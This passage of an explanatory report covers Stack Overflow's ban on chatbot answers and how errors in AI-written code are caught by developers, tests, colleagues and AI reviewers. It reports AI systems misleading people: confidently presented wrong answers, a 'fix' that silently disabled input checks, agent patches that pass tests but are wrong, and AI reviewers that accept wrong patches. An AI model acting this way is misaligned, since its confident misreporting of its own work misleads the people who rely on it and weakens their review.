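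Neither study measured what a developer would have noticed or believed. An experiment with current agents would need a control group and a record of whether people ask for security, what they check and how sure they are. Developers may also learn less from reading the code than they used to. In Andročec's applications, a developer who read only the generated code would have seen it improve but missed the new warnings, which concerned packages the agent had installed.

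## Stack Overflow's ban on chatbot answers

Stack Overflow had to deal with well-written wrong answers almost as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By Monday, 5 December, the site had temporarily banned answers written with the chatbot, Platformer's *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT* reported that week. Six months later, the site's volunteer moderators went on strike because the company that runs it had told them to stop removing most suspected AI answers. Meanwhile, programmers were posting far fewer questions, though researchers disagree about how much of that decline ChatGPT caused.

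### Thousands of answers in five days

The moderators gave three reasons for the ban. First, too many of the answers were wrong. In the announcement quoted in VICE's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*, they called posting them "substantially harmful" to the site and its users. Second, the wrong answers looked as if they might be good. Third, checking the answers took a lot of work. According to ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*, members had posted thousands of them, and recognising a bad one often took a detailed read by someone who knew the subject.

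Stack Overflow awards reputation points for answers that others vote up, which gave members a reason to post answers they had not checked. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) describes how newcomers pasted in ChatGPT's answers to collect points quickly.

The ban covered correct answers too. ITPro reported that moderators could sanction users who kept posting ChatGPT's answers, even if the posts would otherwise have been acceptable. Roughly half of GPT-3.5's answers in the Purdue audit contained no error, so the ban kept a fair amount of useful material off the site.

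### Sixty answers an hour, six checks an hour

Answers appear on Stack Overflow without prior approval, and readers then check them by voting, commenting and editing. Members with more reputation have more powers, from flagging and editing posts to deleting them jointly with other members. Members also elect a few moderators, who can act alone in difficult cases.

This works as long as experts can check answers at least as fast as people post them. Suppose pasting in a chatbot's answer takes one minute and checking it takes an expert ten. (The Purdue researchers needed 25 minutes per answer, though they were labelling every sentence.) One person can then post 60 answers in an hour, and an expert would need ten hours to check them. Volunteers have to check the correct answers too, because they don't know in advance which are wrong.

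If $a$ answers arrive each day and volunteers can check $c$, the backlog after $t$ days is

$$\text{backlog}=(a-c)\,t \qquad \text{when } a>c$$

In an invented example, a site receives 1,000 chatbot answers a day, and its volunteers have 100 hours a day, enough to check 600 of them. The backlog grows by 400 a day and reaches 12,000 after a month. With 20% more volunteers, 280 answers a day would still go unchecked. The backlog keeps growing as long as answers arrive faster than volunteers can check them, and in the meantime readers see unchecked answers next to checked ones.

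Under a ban, moderators have to decide whether a chatbot wrote an answer rather than whether the answer is right. If that takes one minute per answer, a moderator can check 1,000 answers in about 17 hours. But moderators will sometimes be wrong and punish people who wrote their own answers. In a Purdue study, participants identified ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time, but they saw it beside a human answer and knew that one of the two came from a machine.

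### The company's case against the moderators

On 29 May 2023, the company privately told moderators to stop suspending people for AI-generated content in general. It published the full text of this instruction only in July, on Meta Stack Exchange. The company had run AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text, on posts from before ChatGPT's release. The detectors flagged 32% of these posts as AI-written, with a margin of error of 6 percentage points. Requiring several detectors to agree reduced the rate to about 12%.

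These are the shares of human posts that the detectors would flag. The share of flagged posts that are human is different and depends on how common AI answers are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers come from a chatbot, each detector catches 90% of those, and two detectors miss answers independently of each other.

| Rule | Chatbot answers flagged | Human answers flagged | Flagged answers that were human |
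|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90 of 100 | 288 of 900 | 76% |
| Two detectors agree | 81 of 100 | 108 of 900 | 57% |

If 500 of the 1,000 answers came from a chatbot, the last column would fall to 26% and 13%. The company confused the share of human posts that are flagged with the share of flagged posts that are human. It estimated that detectors would flag about half of human posts if a positive from either of two detectors was enough, then concluded that half of all flagged posts could be human. Its practical point was still sound, because even a 13% share would mean suspending many innocent people.

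The company also worried about bias against people whose first language isn't English. It cited research in which detectors misjudged 45% to 80% of such writers' texts. On its own sites, users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for AI use as their level of participation would predict, and users in the United States received 0.6 times as many. The company therefore accepted only a freely given admission by the author as evidence. Telltale text, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff, counted as an admission.

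### The moderators' reply

Moderators objected that the company had tested the wrong thing. Wu and colleagues found that moderators said they relied mainly on their own rules of thumb rather than on detectors. If so, the 32% measures the detectors' errors rather than how often moderators accused someone falsely.

The country figures are ambiguous too. One member pointed out on Meta Stack Exchange that a country could have more suspensions because more people there were posting ChatGPT's answers. People who find English difficult may have had more reason to use ChatGPT. Only the company could link large numbers of users to locations, so nobody else could investigate.

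Under the new rules, moderators could still suspend people who repeatedly posted poor answers, but they had to check an answer's content to show that it was poor. That slow work had overwhelmed them in December. Another member pointed out that the company was demanding more accuracy from moderators than from the answers.

On 5 June, moderators published an open letter and stopped work. They said in a statement, quoted in IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023), that many people believed AI answers would "drive the value of the sites to zero". Other members stopped asking, answering and voting. Volunteers also switched off SmokeDetector, a community-built tool that finds spam. Spam and unhandled reports piled up, especially on Stack Overflow.

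The dispute was only partly about AI. Wu and colleagues analysed 2,070 messages about the strike and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. Many traced their distrust of the company to 2019, when it removed a well-known moderator without warning. They were also angry that it had stopped publishing its regular archive of the sites' content. One former moderator doubted that the same AI problem would have caused a strike in 2015. The interviewees volunteered after the researchers contacted 195 people, many through the moderators' own chat server, so the study probably reflects the strikers' view better than the company's.

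### How the strike ended

The two sides reached an agreement on 2 August 2023. The company withdrew its policy, and the executive who announced the withdrawal on Meta Stack Exchange apologised to moderators who had read the policy as an accusation of racism. An interim policy let moderators act on suspected AI answers again if they had one strong sign or several weak ones, but they had to be able to explain their decisions if staff asked. The company also agreed to warn people about the ban when they pasted text into the answer box.

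The signs are secret. The moderators asked for this because a published list would help people disguise chatbot answers. But ordinary members therefore can't judge whether the signs are reliable or whether they still disadvantage people writing in a second language. A moderator who had seen the list called the signs "common sense" and said things were much as they had been before the dispute.

DevClass reported that the company also promised to change how it communicated with moderators and to keep publishing its archive, though it might charge firms that build language models. Some members had already lost patience and moved to Codidact, a non-profit site with a similar design, but it remained small. One person who had helped to set up an alternative told Wu and colleagues that communities fragment rather than migrate.

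It is harder to tell whether the ban improved the site, because it began five days after ChatGPT was released. *Unraveling the Impact* compared Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a forum on Reddit. Relative to AskProgramming, answers on Stack Overflow became longer and more complex after the ban, and they received more upvotes. But members posted fewer questions and answers, and the number of first-time contributors seems to have fallen. The upvotes show that readers liked the remaining answers better, but that is weaker evidence of improvement than checking whether the answers were correct.

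### Measuring the fall in questions

Da Silva and colleagues counted 543,533 Stack Overflow answers in a period before ChatGPT's release and 425,391 in a period after it, a drop of 22%. The number of questions with an accepted answer fell by 26%. Some of this decline would have happened anyway, because the site had been shrinking for years.

*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods* (2023) tried to separate the two causes with a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change on Stack Overflow with the change on sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. If posts fell by 30% on Stack Overflow and 10% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be a drop of 1 − 0.70/0.90, or about 22%. The method assumes that all the sites would have followed the same trend without ChatGPT.

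The researchers compared Stack Overflow with four other sites and found that it declined significantly more. Six months after ChatGPT's release, its members were writing about 20,000 fewer posts a week. Weekly posts had previously been falling by about 7,000 a year, so the new decline was nearly six times as fast. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs estimated the effect at 25% in the 2024 version, according to *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026).

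There are other explanations for at least part of the decline. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the site's long decline to around 2014. The site's unfriendliness may help explain that decline, but not why it sped up so sharply at the end of 2022. The ban is harder to rule out, because it took effect the same week that ChatGPT was released and may have driven away some contributors. The strike can't explain the 25% decline, because it began after the six-month period had ended.

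People didn't abandon every forum for ChatGPT. The Reddit study examined communities where people ask for information that a chatbot could supply, and ruled out a decline of more than 3.4% in the first six months. Programmers may have switched sooner because ChatGPT was good at code, or because they liked Stack Overflow less than other people liked their forums.

Posting also fell sooner than readership. In 2023, Stack Overflow told The Pragmatic Engineer that traffic was only about 5% below the previous year's, despite a 14% fall that April, which the company attributed to developers trying GPT-4.

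### Which questions went first

Researchers Neha Sharma and Simin Li found that posts on existing topics fell by 13.4% in the months after ChatGPT's release, while posts that combined topics in a new way rose by 3.9%, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders*. Sharma concluded that people still have a role in solving problems that nobody has solved before.

That role has since shrunk. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) classified 30 Stack Overflow questions a day over five years. The share of basic questions fell from 33% before ChatGPT to about 7% three years after its release, and the share of intermediate ones fell from 53% to 35%. The share of advanced questions must therefore have risen from about 13% to 58%.

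But these are shares of a much smaller total. Members posted about 109,000 questions in November 2022 and 3,862 in December 2025, according to counts by KIberblick and Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall*. Applying the shares to those totals gives roughly 14,400 advanced questions in the first month and 2,200 in the second, a fall of about 85%. The estimate is crude, but members clearly posted far fewer difficult questions than before.

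The evidence on who left is mixed. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites a study in which newer users accounted for most of the decline, while experienced contributors stayed active. Wu and colleagues cite another in which heavy users in particular wrote fewer and worse answers. If the second study is right, the site lost some of the people best able to correct mistakes.

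### One reader or many

On a public thread, the person who asked doesn't have to notice an error, because someone else may. Suppose that one viewer in 500 would notice a particular mistake and point it out. The chance that at least one of $n$ viewers does so is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{500}\right)^n$$

The most viewed questions in the Purdue audit averaged about 28,750 views, enough to make a correction almost certain. The least viewed averaged 42, which gives an 8% chance of a correction. So public checking protects readers of popular threads far better than readers of obscure ones, and chatbots also make more mistakes on obscure questions. These estimates assume that viewers act independently. Real viewers don't, and they may stop questioning an answer once it has many votes.

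In a private chat, only the programmer who asked the question sees the answer. They may be better able to find an error than a passing visitor to Stack Overflow, because they have the failing program in front of them. But if they find it, nobody else learns of the correction, and the next person with the same question may get the same wrong answer.

Public checking misses errors too. Many of the snippets that Hamer and colleagues examined still had security flaws after years on the site, and nobody has to update an answer when a library changes. A beginner who expects a rude reply may not post at all, and then nobody on the site can correct their mistakes. For that person, a chatbot that is usually right may well be an improvement.

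### The site in late 2026

The "temporary" ban outlasted the strike. It was still in force when the company began testing its own AI answers, according to DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*. The experiment, called Answer Assistant, was initially limited to network sites whose moderators had agreed to take part. It hid each AI answer until members had verified and edited it. Unchecked answers could still pile up, but readers would not see them.

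The company also sells what members wrote. Its deal to supply data to OpenAI led some users to delete or alter their answers in protest, and ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers* reported that the site suspended some of them. In October 2026, the company's blog advertised this data as "decades of verified, technical knowledge". Unpaid members did much of that verification, and they now have much less new material to verify. KIberblick counted 969 questions in September 2026, or about 32 a day. Volunteers could probably keep up with checking the answers to those if enough of them still visit the site.

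## Who finds the errors in AI-written code at work

At a company, AI-written code may go through several checks that a private chat lacks. The programmer who asked for the code can read or run it, automated tests and security scanners can examine it, and a colleague or another AI system can review it. Users then run into some of the remaining errors. All of these checks miss errors. In recent studies, a quarter of developers read every line, nearly one in five AI-written fixes that passed a set of tests failed a stricter set, and current AI reviewers accepted at least 45% of the wrong fixes they were given. Some code also skips checks because people can't keep up with the amount that AI produces.

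### The programmer who asked

The person who asked for the code usually knows best what it should do, and may be the only one who looks at it. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh who use AI coding assistants, about three quarters of them software engineers. A quarter said they thoroughly read every line before running it, 45% said they read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% said they skimmed it or ran it straight away. All but one had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug.

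The 99.1% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a single bug was enough to count. A developer who has accepted one faulty piece of code in a thousand would give the same answer as one who accepts faulty code every week. Developers would probably give similar answers about code from human colleagues.

People who read more carefully reported accepting buggy code less often. The correlation was −0.53, on a scale where −1 would mean that the most careful readers always reported the fewest bugs. Careful readers were also less likely to say they accept code because it "looks right" (−0.68). But each person answered both questions on the same questionnaire, so a generally conscientious person may have described themselves favorably in both answers. Someone who reads little may also never discover some of the bugs they accepted. The survey therefore can't show how many errors careful reading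 prevents.

The most common check was to run the code and look at the output (73%). Running code exposes crashes and obviously wrong results, but a quick demonstration can miss other bugs. Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers build an application and collected examples of such bugs. In one, two halves of a program had come to use different formats for the data they exchanged. In another, an AI's fix had silently disabled the checks on user input. The researchers report that only people who had set aside time to read the code caught such errors. Reading also misses errors, however. Programmers in the assertion experiment caught only about half of the wrong assertions, even though each was only about a line long.

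One survey respondent described being misled much as the Purdue participants had been. The AI had explained its approach and listed the unusual cases it claimed to handle, and the developer merged the change after skimming it. "The confident tone did the reviewing for me," the developer wrote. Another developer's reason was money rather than trust. They accepted doubtful code because the AI company charges for every token, and rejecting the code would have wasted money already spent.

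### Novices and experts

Experienced developers in the Bangladesh survey were much more likely to read every line. The published percentages imply that 21 of the 41 people with eight or more years' experience did so, compared with 8 of the 72 with up to seven years. The share hardly changed within the first seven years, so the difference may have more to do with learning to program long before AI assistants existed than with a skill that grows steadily.

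In the observed sessions, the researchers asked each developer to explain, fix or change a part of the application they had just built. The only three who couldn't find the relevant code were juniors. Another junior, who had written the critical code by hand, went straight to the right file. Two developers with more experience had typed almost nothing but were just as quick, because their teams' instruction files had made the AI organise the code in a way they already knew. A junior who writes or reads the important parts may therefore be better able to find an error than a senior who does neither.

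Scientists who program often have nobody else to check their work. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 researchers' accounts of a recent task they did with AI. Of these researchers, 53% mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% said that another person had reviewed it. The true shares may be higher, because the analysis counted only explicitly described checks and treated ambiguous phrases like "I tested it" as running the code.

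Researchers described similar checks regardless of their programming experience, but their confidence differed. Less experienced programmers had more confidence in the AI's ability to do the task than in their own, while experienced programmers had more confidence in themselves. People who were more confident in the AI and in themselves were also more confident that they could evaluate its output, but this last kind of confidence was not reliably related to the checks they reported. A programmer who says they can judge the code may therefore have checked it no more than one who is unsure.

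### Tests and security scanners

A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. It can run again after every change, but it covers only the cases its author thought of. A test with customer numbers already in ascending order would not have exposed the faulty line that removed repeats but lost the order.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives an idea of how often tests miss errors in AI-written code. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problem reports from public software projects, each with tests that people had screened for fairness. AI agents had submitted patches (code changes) to solve these problems. Of the 14,446 patches that passed the original tests, 2,682 (18.6%) failed a stricter set. This rate is for difficult problems in established projects, and the share of patches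 that are actually wrong could be lower because some of the stricter tests may require behaviour not specified in the problem report.

If an AI misunderstands a request and writes both the program and its tests, the wrong program may pass them. A test that the programmer wrote beforehand, or one taken from a user's bug report, is a more independent check.

A security scanner looks for known kinds of flaw, such as user input joined into an SQL command, a weak cipher or a package with a published vulnerability, so it can catch problems that never show up in normal use. But it usually has no information about what a particular application is meant to allow. For example, the code for the profile page that let anyone edit another person's profile looks ordinary, and only someone who knows the rule it breaks would see the mistake.

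Someone still has to decide which of a scanner's warnings matter. A scanner that checks only a company's own code also misses flaws in outside packages, like those the coding agents added in Andročec's experiment.

### A colleague's review

A colleague can notice that a change solves the wrong problem, duplicates existing code or breaks an unwritten rule. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 19,450 comments on pull requests by AI agents. Besides mistakes in how the code worked, reviewers raised concerns about documentation, structure, style, testing and security, many of which tests would have missed.

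All this depends on someone reviewing the code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular public projects and found that 61% received no review. A comparison with human-written code in the same projects suggests that people neglect AI-written code less than this figure alone implies.

| Who reviewed the pull request | Written by AI agents (9,616) | Written by people (5,574) |
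|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Both | 24.4% | 14.3% |

People reviewed about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones (the sum of the last two rows). But about 26% of their comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with 2% of their comments on human work. The researchers counted nearly everything else as human review, including remarks as short as "thanks", so the 30% figure probably overstates how often a person looked for errors.

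*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in the public code of organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. This suggests that a few people who submit many AI-written changes account for most of the difference.

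The best evidence of how extra code affects reviewers comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21 pull requests a month each in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. More developers were also active, so the company's total grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

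The company dealt with this mainly by using AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also left written comments on fewer pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without any comment stayed at about half. An approval without a comment doesn't show whether the reviewer read the code carefully.

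Reviewers seemed to check AI-written code at least as carefully as other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month and adjusted for size, AI-written ones received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. The larger problem was that each reviewer had twice as many pull requests to review.

### Does distrust lead to checking?

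Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people from 31 countries with experience of code review for *Plausible Is Not Enough*. Of these, 65% initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. If they couldn't verify part of an AI-written change in the time available, 44% would block it until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19% for human-written code.

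They also said they relied less on tests when reviewing AI-written changes. Only 24% usually approved these once tests covered the risky behaviour, compared with 41% for human-written changes. Over half said they first wanted to think through all the critical cases themselves. That caution is sensible, since nearly a fifth of the patches that passed their original tests failed stricter ones. But reviewers at a company like the one He and colleagues studied may not have enough time for it.

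Experiments give less reason to think that distrust improves checking. Rahman and colleagues describe one by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as human-written or AI-written. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to study people reviewing human-written Python code with hidden faults, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. Participants spent longer on the code labelled as AI-generated but did not examine it differently. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), the supposed author's job title influenced reviewers' ratings, but a statement that the author had used AI did not.

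Rahman and colleagues also cite a conflicting study of 28 students, in which those who knew that code came from an AI did more of some kinds of checking and performed better. The experiments used different tasks and measured different things. Even a reviewer who distrusts AI-written code may miss an error in it because the code is hard to follow.

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), the largest survey of trust in AI output, measured attitudes, so it can't establish who finds the errors. The table shows how 14,304 people answered its question about their trust in AI output at work.

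| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |

The company adds up the four answers that express some trust and reports a rise from 31% in 2025 to 87% in 2026. The two years aren't comparable, because the 2026 answers let people say *when* they trust AI. Computing's *Stack Overflow developer survey identifies "trust gap" in AI development tools* reported that 46% distrusted AI output in 2025. Someone in that group could have answered in 2026 that they trust AI only for low-risk tasks, and been counted in the 87% without changing their mind.

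Distrust doesn't keep most programmers from using AI. Stack Overflow found that 73% of people who use coding assistants or agents do so every day. But distrust may influence what they use AI for. When developing with AI, 67% mainly generated code in areas they knew well, while only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot systems that customers rely on. Choosing familiar work is a reasonable precaution because errors are easier to notice there.

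Nearly half of the respondents trust AI when they can easily verify its output, but a programmer may feel that running the code once counts as verifying it. In the Bangladesh survey, almost three times as many people checked AI code by running it as by using unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately.

### Better models and less careful readers

The share of answers that are wrong and get past the reader is

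$$\text{undetected errors}=\text{error rate}\times\text{share of errors missed}$$

In the table's GPT-3.5 row, the first number comes from the Purdue audit and the second from the study of twelve programmers. The other two rows are invented to illustrate what could happen with a better model.

| Case | Wrong answers | Share missed | Wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue figures | 52% | 39% | 20% |
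| Illustration: better model, equally careful reader | 10% | 39% | 4% |
| Illustration: better model, less careful reader | 10% | 70% | 7% |

Even the 20% is a rough estimate. It combines an audit of 517 answers with a user study of just five wrong ones, and assumes those five were typical.

In the last row, the reader checks less carefully because the model is usually right. This raises the undetected error rate from 4% to 7%, still well below the original 20%. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, that rate can't exceed 10% even if nobody checks, so complacency alone could not cancel out the improvement.

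Programmers who accept more AI-written code could end up with more undetected errors, even if a smaller share of answers contain them. Someone who accepts three times as many answers, with undetected errors in 7% of them, takes on 21 such errors for every 20 they had before. If newer models stop making obvious mistakes, the remaining errors will also be harder to find, and an equally careful reader will miss more than 39% of them.

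### AI reviewers

Companies hope AI can make up for the shortage of human attention. In 2024, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT, so that the people who rate answers for training would miss fewer of them. CriticGPT helped people find bugs, but it also reported problems that did not exist. Like CriticGPT, AI reviewers in 2026 miss real errors and raise false alarms.

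Shen and colleagues measured both with three current Claude models. They chose 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites. All had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong by the researchers' standard. The models could read the project's code and write and run their own tests, but could not access the internet, the official fix or the stricter tests. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before giving a verdict.

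| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 47% | 6% | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 65% | 6% | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 60% | 9% | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 49% | 9% | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 78% | 6% | 0.2 cents |
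| Haiku 5.5, medium | 64% | 20% | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | 0.8 cents |

Each model accepted a smaller share of wrong patches at higher effort. At low effort, Opus judged 18 patches without reasoning first and accepted all of them, including 6 wrong ones. When the models rejected a wrong patch, they usually named the defect that the stricter test had exposed, so a developer would have known what to fix.

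Suppose such a reviewer checks 1,000 patches that have passed their tests, and 167 of them are wrong, the same proportion as in the full set of Django patches. At its highest setting, Opus would reject about 91 of the wrong patches and miss 76. It would also reject about 48 of the 833 correct ones. The share of wrong patches among those accepted would fall from 16.7% to about 9%, and roughly a third of the rejections would be false alarms. At 12 cents a patch, this is a useful second check. It is a poor replacement for a person who understands the project, although nobody in this study measured how many of the same errors a person would have caught.

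The results depend on what counts as wrong. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, an AI judge decided that the problem report didn't require the behaviour that the stricter test checked. It found a clear requirement in only 6 cases. So the reviewers may have been right to accept some of the patches that were counted as their mistakes. Without the 32 disputed patches, the sample was too small to show reliably that more effort helped.

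Shen and colleagues also changed 11 of the 90 labels after collecting the reviews, but they rechecked every label against written rules, and the main conclusions held with the original labels. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that uses AI reviewers. However, their results do little to promote the tool, and they published their data.

Django's code and its fixes are public, and Opus could reproduce 67% of the new lines in the official fixes from the problem reports alone. It accepted 71% of wrong patches when its reasoning drew on memory of the fix, compared with 46% otherwise. Perhaps wrong patches seemed correct because they resembled the remembered fix, or perhaps the patches for which Opus drew on memory were harder to judge for other reasons.

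Asking the same model for a second review adds little. When the researchers had Opus repeat 20 of its high-effort reviews, it gave the same verdict every time. Two reviewers who each missed 45% of errors independently would together miss only about 20%, but a reviewer that repeats its own verdicts still misses 45%. A different AI model could catch more, unless it tends to make the same mistakes. A person who knows what the customer asked for has information that both models may lack.

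### Errors found after release

If an error gets through every check, someone may still find it later and undo the change with a reversion, a new pull request that removes the effects of an earlier one. At the company that doubled its output, the share of pull requests that were reversions fell slightly. The researchers also found that, in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

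These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they don't show that the code contained few errors. An error leads to a reversion only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular pull request and decides that removing the change is better than repairing it. The share of reversions could therefore stay the same while the code gets worse.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
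| Pull requests merged | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Containing an error | 50 (5%) | 200 (10%) |
| Errors that someone notices and traces | 20 | 40 |
| Reversions | 10 (1%) | 20 (1%) |

Here the error rate doubles, but people trace a smaller share of the errors, perhaps because they have less time or know the code less well. In both cases, half of the traced errors lead to a reversion, so the reversion rate the company sees stays at 1%.

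The researchers also estimated that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers were opening 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The extra fixes could mean that AI-written code had more bugs, or that AI had given developers time to repair old ones. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no access to the company's bug reports. They also checked for follow-up fixes only two weeks ahead and didn't count failures in the released product.

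Users notice different errors than developers do because they use the software with their own data and in ways nobody tested. They will report a crash or a missing order, but they are much less likely to report a plausible wrong number or a security flaw, such as a page that lets an attacker delete their links. The software still seems to work in those cases, and an attacker may be the first to notice a security flaw.

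In science, an error may go unnoticed until other researchers check the published work. O'Brien and colleagues note that mistakes in code have already forced researchers to retract findings in healthcare and public policy.
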